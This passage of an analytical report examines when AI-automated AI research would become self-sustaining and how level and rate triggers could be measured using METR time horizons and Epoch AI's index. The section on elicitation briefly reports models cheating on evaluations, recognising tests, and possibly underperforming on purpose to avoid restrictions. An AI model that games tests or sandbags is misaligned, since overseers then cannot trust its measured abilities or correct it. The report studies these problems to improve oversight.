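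Measuring a single company may also fail to show that the threshold has been crossed. If two companies' own loops each have an R of 0.7, and each also benefits from the other's improvements with a strength of 0.4, the pair has an R of 1.1. Either company could correctly measure its own loop as well below the threshold and miss that the two together had crossed it. In Burtsev's simulation, three research groups that were each below 1 but shared their advances freely moved from AGI to superintelligence faster than groups that shared little.

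Burtsev chose the values in these simulations to illustrate the mechanism, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly.

### What the available numbers imply

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate as much of the condition as existing data allow. In their formulation, the product of three factors must exceed 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of AI capability to software efficiency.

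They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models gain about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. Feedback is then self-sustaining if each 6.5-point gain raises research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, which is how strongly research effort responds to capability. As a rough check, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points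 is 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the reported 9% would be enough. But staff probably overestimate their gains. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a factor of 1.4 to 2, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4% per point. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold a year lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI coding work had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort would lower the return to research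 and raise the threshold.

The 9% is also an average. If the effect of one more point had risen steadily from zero in early 2025, its latest value would be about 17%, above the 15% threshold. So the calculation does not rule out that feedback has recently become self-sustaining. Settling this would require measuring the gain from one model to the next, but the usual surveys compare working with AI to working without it.

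### Whether a shortage of chips breaks the loop

The simple model leaves out experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If experiments are as important as this split suggests, s can stay far below 1 even when AI has replaced every researcher.

If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its effect on research. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI took over the researchers' work and the supply of experiments stayed fixed, s would therefore be roughly one third, and r would have to exceed about 3. That is above Forethought's whole range for a fixed number of chips, though that range already includes some allowance for scarce experiments.

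Forethought replies that the supply of experiments would grow, because better software reduces the computation each experiment needs and so lets the same chips run more of them. If that computation falls in proportion to the gain in efficiency, s goes back to 1. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Abundant AI labour could also catch errors before an experiment starts, or stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear.

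But some ideas cannot be tested on small models. Epoch AI's newsletter cites a GPT-4.5 researcher who found that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Other ideas disappoint at small scale but work at large scale. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have achieved little. If the tests that matter have to be about as large as the leading models, their cost does not fall while those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace experiment compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

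AI labour also faces limits that more chips would not necessarily remove. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than that of human contributors. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and adding AI researchers helps little if they all pursue the same idea.

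How much this matters depends on how quickly methods for dividing up work improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition applies. If they improve more slowly than that number grows but faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for sustained acceleration, and past growth rates alone cannot show whether it will occur.

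#### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Training compute may also explain much of what looks like software progress. In 2025 work discussed by Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale of computation and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation. Extrapolating to the scale of recent large models gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of the measured gain would then come from companies using a few good ideas at an ever larger scale. Estimates of r count this gain as a result of research effort, so they are too high.

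Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in an appendix. In the usual model, capability is software efficiency times training compute. Suppose instead that efficiency counts only up to the amount of training compute, which is 10 units. Raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips, so automated research would soon stop increasing capability.

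The same appendix counters that researchers may have found so many ideas that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for ideas that make better use of a fixed number, as university researchers already do. Ho adds that better training data might not depend on scale in the same way, and notes that models improved in the year before the newsletter without much growth in training compute. The experiments were also small, and the figure of 20,000 requires extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

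The objection justifies less confidence in estimates of r above 1, but the evidence does not show that r is below 1. Ho is sceptical overall but still estimates about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within one year.

### A band that moves

The models thus have a threshold, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of AI capability. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, capability runs from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current research approach), with AGI at 0.5. As models improve, more of each gain survives the development process, which raises R, but research also gets harder, which lowers it. R starts at 0.75, passes 1 at a capability of about 0.11, peaks at 1.06 and falls below 1 again at about 0.30. Feedback is self-sustaining only while R is above 1, a range that ends well before AGI.

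Small changes in the recursive gain (a) move the band a long way. The scenario assumes a gain of 3. At 2.8, R never reaches 1, and at 4 it is at 1 from the start. Setting a level trigger would require knowing the gain to within a few percent, and nobody has measured it. New ideas can also open another band after the first has closed, because they make research easier again.

The band may differ between companies. A company with more chips can test more of its AI researchers' ideas. If Anthropic removed its code review bottleneck, more of Claude's work would reach the next model. R would then rise without any change in Claude, so a test of the model alone would not detect the increase.

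Some periods of self-sustaining feedback may be short. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will improve some parts of model development much more than others. If the code that runs a model on its chips is already half as efficient as it could be, AI can at most double its efficiency, however quickly it does so. They also think AI could become much better at research tasks with easily checked results while improving more slowly at everything else. A level trigger based on general ability could then miss a feedback loop driven by research skills alone.

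All this weakens the case for a fixed level, though more for some levels than for others. In the simple model, feedback would become self-sustaining just as AI replaces the whole research staff only by coincidence. It happens earlier if returns are high and never happens if they are low. A precautionary level would be near the bottom of the plausible range, which is AI doing about half of the research if we use Forethought's upper figure of 2. Such a trigger may well fire years too early or for no reason, and the company would need to revise it as its supply of chips and the difficulty of research changed.

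### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computation came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

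Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased work, but they also have commercial reasons to believe in automated research. Some academics said that colleagues who discuss such scenarios risk looking like cranks. The interviews don't show how common each view is, because the interviewers did not randomly select the 182 people they invited. The interviews also predate most of the progress of 2026.

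One company researcher expected a definite threshold, a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can judge and rank its own answers well enough to improve without human help. Others thought the hard part would be choosing good ideas, which even experienced people do badly. Several would watch for AI that works independently for longer stretches, and one suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive.

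The group was split on whether to set red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is meant to capture. Another participant worried that a line could be set too early and hold back useful work, or too late to be of use. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and the most common proposals included mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their own research.

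## Testing whether a model has reached the chosen level

When a level is written in words, such as "can replace our researchers", no one can clearly judge whether a model has reached it until someone chooses the tasks, the required success rate and what to do when the result is uncertain. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had met this goal. *Research acceleration* defined the intern as a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days.

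"Can carry out" might mean succeeding nine times in ten or one time in four. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If the goal had required unaided success on half of these tasks, OpenAI would have missed it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

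METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a task length and a success rate rather than with a vague verb. METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, using the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. A model attempts each task six times, using a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes back the results.

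METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which success falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For p to be 80%, (t / h)^k has to be one quarter. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of four hours if k is 1 but only one hour if k is 0.5, so a trigger has to specify the success rate.

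The shape of the fitted curve also affects the measured time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A company might prefer to set its trigger at 99% success, but METR would need many more very short tasks to measure that.

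A time horizon also averages over uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The same multiple of human time can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

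### At the top of the task suite

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because it is hard to fit a curve when the model fails too few tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the others. No task takes more than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is longer than any task in the suite.

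*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the older Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose a company had promised to halt at 40 hours. Neither model would trigger the halt if the rule required proof that a model is above the limit, but both would if the company had to halt unless it could show that a model is below it. With measurements this imprecise, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, so the rule has to specify that burden in advance.

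Changing the test suite can also change whether a model counts as having reached the level. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. A trigger set at three hours would have fired even though the model had not changed.

A level trigger is also exposed to errors in the human times, which largely cancel when someone measures a rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in these times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the human attempts that failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times, however, moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are double their true values, every horizon is doubled too, but the time from one doubling to the next stays the same.

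Longer tasks help narrow the interval around a model's estimate, but they are expensive. *Time Horizon 1.1* more than doubled the number of long tasks, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars.

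*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, introduces a new suite that adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. According to figures from The Information, repeated in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and task length doubles every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, so the company in the example would now be at its limit. The two-month red line proposed on LessWrong is still about nine times as long.

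A company that ties its trigger to METR's time horizon may have no measurement for the model in question. METR does not test every important model, and in August 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A test takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer.

### When research benchmarks stop ruling anything out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The time horizon was partly a response to this problem, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* noted that individual benchmarks were saturating faster and faster.

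A model that fails tasks much easier than a researcher's job cannot replace the researcher, but passing those tasks doesn't show that it can. Once models had saturated Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour software tasks, the tasks could therefore no longer rule out that a model had reached the company's entry-level researcher threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult and subjective to judge whether its model had reached the threshold, and it did not rely on that judgment alone. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than that one. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, because work on safeguards no longer had to wait for a firm answer.

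Staff opinion can supply some of the missing evidence. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its scaffold, and four thought it could. A company could turn such a survey into a test by deciding beforehand how many yes answers would mean the model had reached the chosen level. But the result would still depend on which employees it asked and how well each had learned to use the model.

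### Test tasks are tidier than research

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Real research draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with a company's code and judgement about what is worth doing. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who knows the project.

OpenAI's records suggest that the difference is large. In October, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 35% of those in the next range. A logistic curve through those two figures, using the midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The curve is crude, but its 50% horizon is far below a work week.

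*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at 80% success. For the same models, horizons derived from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are approximate because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch Capabilities Index scores. Some of the gap may also come from tasks that were impossible as described. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect model cannot score above 80%.

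An internal record is closer to what a trigger on replacing researchers is meant to detect, but staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they choose harder ones as models improve. The success rate could then stay flat while ability rises. The average also hides large differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A company cannot replace its researchers with agents that fail at an essential part of the job, even if they do the rest well.

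Automatic scoring also overstates the models' abilities. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a well-known coding benchmark. METR's November update tries to measure judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are nonetheless "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. People assign these grades, which brings back some of the subjectivity that Anthropic complained about.

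### Weak elicitation, cheating and models that recognise tests

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. If testers do it badly, a model above the threshold can score below it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

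Even careful testers get different results from different scaffolds. On the same tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 with its old testing software and 78 minutes with the new. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, though that difference could be due to chance. METR tries out scaffolds on a separate, smaller set of tasks before the real test, and checks afterwards that the model had a large enough compute budget. Agents also tend to declare a job finished too early, so in at least one long experiment METR's software prompted them to continue.

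Cheating inflates a model's scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning that found many cases of cheating. METR has people check suspicious runs and correct the scores where necessary.

A developer could also train a model on work that resembles the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's tasks come from a collection with published descriptions. It says Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably faced only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly cybersecurity contests. If so, training on such contests could raise a model's time horizon a good deal without making it better at research. Developers can train on similar tasks even though METR keeps about 85% of its own private.

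A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, especially if it has learned that a high score would lead to restrictions. In November 2026, METR researchers examined 19 alignment tests, which look for harmful behaviour, and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. Models could therefore adapt their behaviour to a test, but this finding doesn't show that they hide their research ability. METR concluded from GPT-5's reasoning that the model was probably not holding back, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident. A trigger that relies on such evidence needs outside testers who can see a model's reasoning and get information from its developer.

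### A measure without a maximum score

METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI agents and people achieve equal results. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets, but their progress levels off sooner, so people achieve more on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. It first estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate of hours came from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates for the other entries.

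Each of six models then worked on the program from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that METR could reproduce when it re-ran their solutions, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. After spending $3,300, Claude Opus 4.8 had made the program about 1.3% faster, the same speedup that $3,300 of human work would have produced.

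The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR's alternative calculations show.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The expenditure horizon has no maximum score because it compares agents with people, who can keep improving the program. Contributors have already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The measure stops working only when agents no longer fall behind people at large budgets. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, the research would be automated by many companies' definitions. The measure would therefore keep working until about the point where a full-automation trigger should fire.

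An earlier trigger would require choosing a dollar figure, and nobody knows which figure corresponds to a dangerous speed-up. The measure also covers only agents working alone, so it misses the gains that people make with AI help. It can also drift, because once AI agents have made the improvements that agents find easily, the next model has fewer left to find. A more capable model may then have an expenditure horizon no longer than its predecessor's.

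### How far below the feared level to set the trigger

A safety margin puts the trigger below the dangerous level, to allow for measurement errors, the time between tests and the time needed to prepare. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a margin based on effective compute. A model that passed the tests was supposed to stay below the dangerous level even if Anthropic increased its effective compute sixfold.

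In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. It lacked techniques to predict with confidence what a sixfold increase would do, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

Even a well-tested sixfold buffer would have lasted only about six months at the 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic estimated for 2018–2024, and about three months at double that rate. Anthropic had lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, so at the doubled rate a model could have used up the buffer halfway to the next test.

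The same problem arises with time horizons. Suppose a company needs eight months to prepare for models with a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so the trigger has to be at 40 hours. If the measured horizon might be only half the true one, the trigger has to be at 20 hours. If progress then speeds up and the horizon doubles every two months, it will double four times in eight months, and the trigger has to be at five hours, with the same allowance for measurement error. A level trigger fires at its set level however fast progress is, but choosing a safe level requires an assumption about that speed.

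A five-hour trigger would have fired early. METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which it first measured in December 2025, is five hours and 20 minutes. Epoch AI's index then kept rising at its existing pace until at least mid-2026, so the company would have carried the burden of its response for half a year with no sign of acceleration. By October, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The trigger would have given ten months' warning, but the company could have taken it for a false alarm if it wasn't willing to wait that long.

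A trigger set too high fails in the opposite way, by missing acceleration it should catch. Anthropic's current level trigger requires models that could replace its entire research staff, and Anthropic did not rely on that trigger when it declared its threshold met in November. A company with only that trigger could have doubled its speed without setting off an alarm. Poor measurement can have the same effect even when the level is right. If Claude Mythos Preview had had a 50-hour horizon in March, METR's test could not have distinguished it from a model with a 20-hour horizon, so Mythos Preview could have passed a 40-hour limit unnoticed.

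## Choosing the progress measure and baseline for a rate trigger

A level trigger needs a good measurement of one model, but a rate trigger compares progress in different years, so it needs a scale on which equal gains in 2023 and 2026 represent equal progress. The scale also needs to extend well above the best models' current scores, because a test they have nearly mastered will show progress slowing even if it isn't.

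The acceleration factor doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or the size of its units. If Epoch AI multiplied every score on its index by ten, the current and baseline rates would both grow tenfold and the factor would stay the same. Stretching one part of the scale more than another does change the factor, and the available measures differ a great deal in this respect.

| Measure | Equal steps mean equal progress? | Runs out of room? | Comparable across years? |
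|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Yes, if every doubling counts the same | No | Hard to establish, because nobody trains old methods at today's scale |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | By assumption | Only if nobody writes harder benchmarks | Fairly well |
| Time horizon | Roughly, if every doubling counts the same | Yes, until METR adds longer tasks | Well for doubling times, less so for the horizons themselves |
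| Software efficiency | Yes, if every doubling counts the same | Not until software nears physical limits | Poorly, since estimates differ enormously |
| Time between model generations | No | No | No, because companies decide what to call a generation |

Many papers call software efficiency "algorithmic efficiency", although better data probably accounts for much of the gain.

### Three models on three scales

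The newsletter Understanding AI lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The table below shows these alongside the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with yearly rates calculated from their release dates (March 2023, December 2024 and August 2025).

| Scale | GPT-4 to o1, per year | o1 to GPT-5, per year | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
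| Task length in minutes | 20 | 220 | 11 |
| Doublings of task length | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Index points | 9.3 | 11.5 | 1.2 |

Measured in minutes, progress accelerated sharply. On Epoch AI's index, the three models lie close to a straight line, and the small acceleration may not be real. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and varying that score within its interval produces acceleration factors between 0.9 and 1.6.

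Minutes of time horizon are a bad scale for a trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was almost seven hours longer. That gain is larger than all the progress in minutes up to Claude Opus 4.5, but it corresponds to a rise of five points on the index.

Five points is also the expected gain for a little over one doubling of the time horizon. When the index was new, a gain of about five points went with one doubling, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that a model's score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. A steady rise on the index and exponential growth in task length are therefore much the same trend measured on different scales. The factors of 1.8 and 1.2 in the table should be closer together, but three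 models are too few to show it.

Neither scale is the true one. Counting doublings treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from eight hours to sixteen, but only by convention. Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, which suggests that the convention fails on short tasks.

### How Epoch AI fits the index

Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so none lasts long enough to supply both a baseline and a current rate. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that links 41 benchmarks. The index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests.

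The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its index score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α from the benchmark scores alone, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. A benchmark is rated as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each model. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

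Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI settles this by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (In the 2025 paper, which fixed the scale differently, GPT-5 scored 2.65.)

The formula also shows why a rate trigger should not use a single benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Models with index scores of 130, 140, 150 and 160 should score about 4%, 25%, 72% and 96% on it. Capability rises by ten index points each time, but the gains on ARC-AGI are 21, 47 and 24 percentage points. On this benchmark alone, progress would appear to more than double in speed and then slow by about half.

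But the steps of the index are equal partly because of its formula. Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same basic S-curve, which it can only shift or stretch. A different family of curves could rank the models in the same order but space them differently. The *FAQ* says only that "in theory" a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A factor of 1.8 under one reasonable curve might be 2.1 under another, so the index is not precise enough for a company to treat exactly 2 as a sharp boundary.

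A trigger has to work at the top of the scale, where scores are least certain. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models yet do well on them. Epoch AI refits all the scores as results come in, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model. A company should therefore calculate the baseline rate and the current rate from the same fit. If it compares today's scores with a baseline from two years ago, some of the measured acceleration may come from the refitting.

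The time horizon is more reliable over the years in one respect, because errors in the human times hardly affected the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time is wrong too.

The time horizon is also too noisy over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, points out that the time-horizon intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The index hardly separates the two models any better, since the top of GPT-4's interval just reaches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130.

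### Anthropic's ninefold year

In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each increase threefold in a year, producing a ninefold gain. That gain has to become 81-fold for the rate to double, because growth compounds and doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. An 18-fold gain would be twice as large as the ninefold gain but only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

Suppose now that the supply of chips keeps growing as before, so that compute still contributes a factor of 3. Efficiency has to supply the rest:

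81 / 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

That is three years of the old efficiency gains in one year. Efficiency would have to double every two and a half months instead of every seven and a half. So on a logarithmic scale, software progress must run three times as fast for overall progress to run twice as fast. If compute stopped growing, software progress would have to run four times as fast (81 = 3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If compute grew 27-fold, software progress would not have to speed up at all, which is why Anthropic also asks whether automated research plausibly explains the doubling.

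The factor of 3 depends on how much of the baseline came from software. The table holds compute growth at threefold and varies the efficiency gain over the range Ho gives in Epoch AI's newsletter.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute, baseline year | Effective compute, doubled rate | Required speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 36-fold | 3.6 |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | 3.0 |
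| 10-fold | 30-fold | 900-fold | 2.5 |
| 50-fold | 150-fold | 22,500-fold | 2.3 |

The required speed-up changes little, but the threshold in effective compute changes enormously. The two middle rows match the speed-up range of 2.5 to 3 that Cotra gives. If a company wrote "81-fold" into its policy and efficiency had actually been growing tenfold a year, the trigger would fire when progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before. A policy should instead state the required speed-up, and the company should calculate the fold increase using the same method for both periods.

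### Why efficiency is so hard to pin down

Ho collects estimates of how fast efficiency improves in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. They range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, which means efficiency doubles every seven years at the low end and every six weeks at the high end.

One method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Usually only a handful of models qualify, and some lines imply gains of 30,000-fold a year. The other method is to fit a statistical model to many systems. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that they clearly don't, and that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the paper's estimate. Neither method fully captures improvements in later stages of training, where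 much of the recent work on reasoning models has gone, because companies publish too little about the compute they use there.

A consistent error would partly cancel in a ratio, but these errors are probably inconsistent because the share of work that goes into later training has grown. Some gains also appear only at large scale, as the comparison of the transformer with an older design showed. When Ho counts those gains properly, he calculates a gain of 2.23-fold a year from that study, far below his own best guess of tenfold. If a company buys chips faster, scale-dependent gains arrive faster too, so its software seems to improve more quickly even if its researchers have found nothing new.

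Effective compute is also hard to measure because it depends on a counterfactual. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as the factor by which an older model's developers would have had to multiply their compute to match a newer model, using their own methods and about three months of adaptation. Nobody runs that experiment at full scale. What counts as matching is also unclear when one model can do things that the other can't do at all. Older studies compared how well models predict text, which misses most of what reasoning training adds. METR resorted to an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the economic value of both models.

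A company can state its threshold in effective compute, but it still has to measure progress with something like an index. Cunningham and colleagues equate a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute with 6.5 index points. At that rate, a ninefold increase in a year is worth about 14 points, which is the index's pace since September 2024, and an 81-fold increase in a year is worth about 29.

### Counting model generations

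OpenAI's rate trigger uses the time between model generations. Anyone can check the release dates, but the company chooses the names. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. Over the next eleven months, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 (as well as a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex). If each of those five counts as a generation, the average interval fell from 29 months to just over two, a 13-fold acceleration. But on the index, OpenAI's pace rose only from about 10 points a year to 12.

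The steps are also uneven. GPT-5.1 took fourteen weeks and scored slightly below GPT-5. GPT-5.2 followed four weeks later and gained 3.7 points.

OpenAI could fix this by specifying how large a generation is. Its own example, the step from o1 to o3, is a gain of 4.4 points. A gain of that size every four weeks would total 57 points a year, about four times the pace since September 2024.

Frequent releases can distort the other measures as well. If a company releases every small improvement, recent months have more data points, and a curve fitted to the data gives those months more weight. To correct for this, Epoch AI draws a line between successive record scores in one version of its analysis and reads off a value for every day.

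### The baseline is a separate choice

Even with a perfect progress measure, the acceleration factor depends on which years are chosen as the baseline. In the next table, the current rate is always 14 index points a year and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline | Points a year | Acceleration factor | Rate that would count as doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
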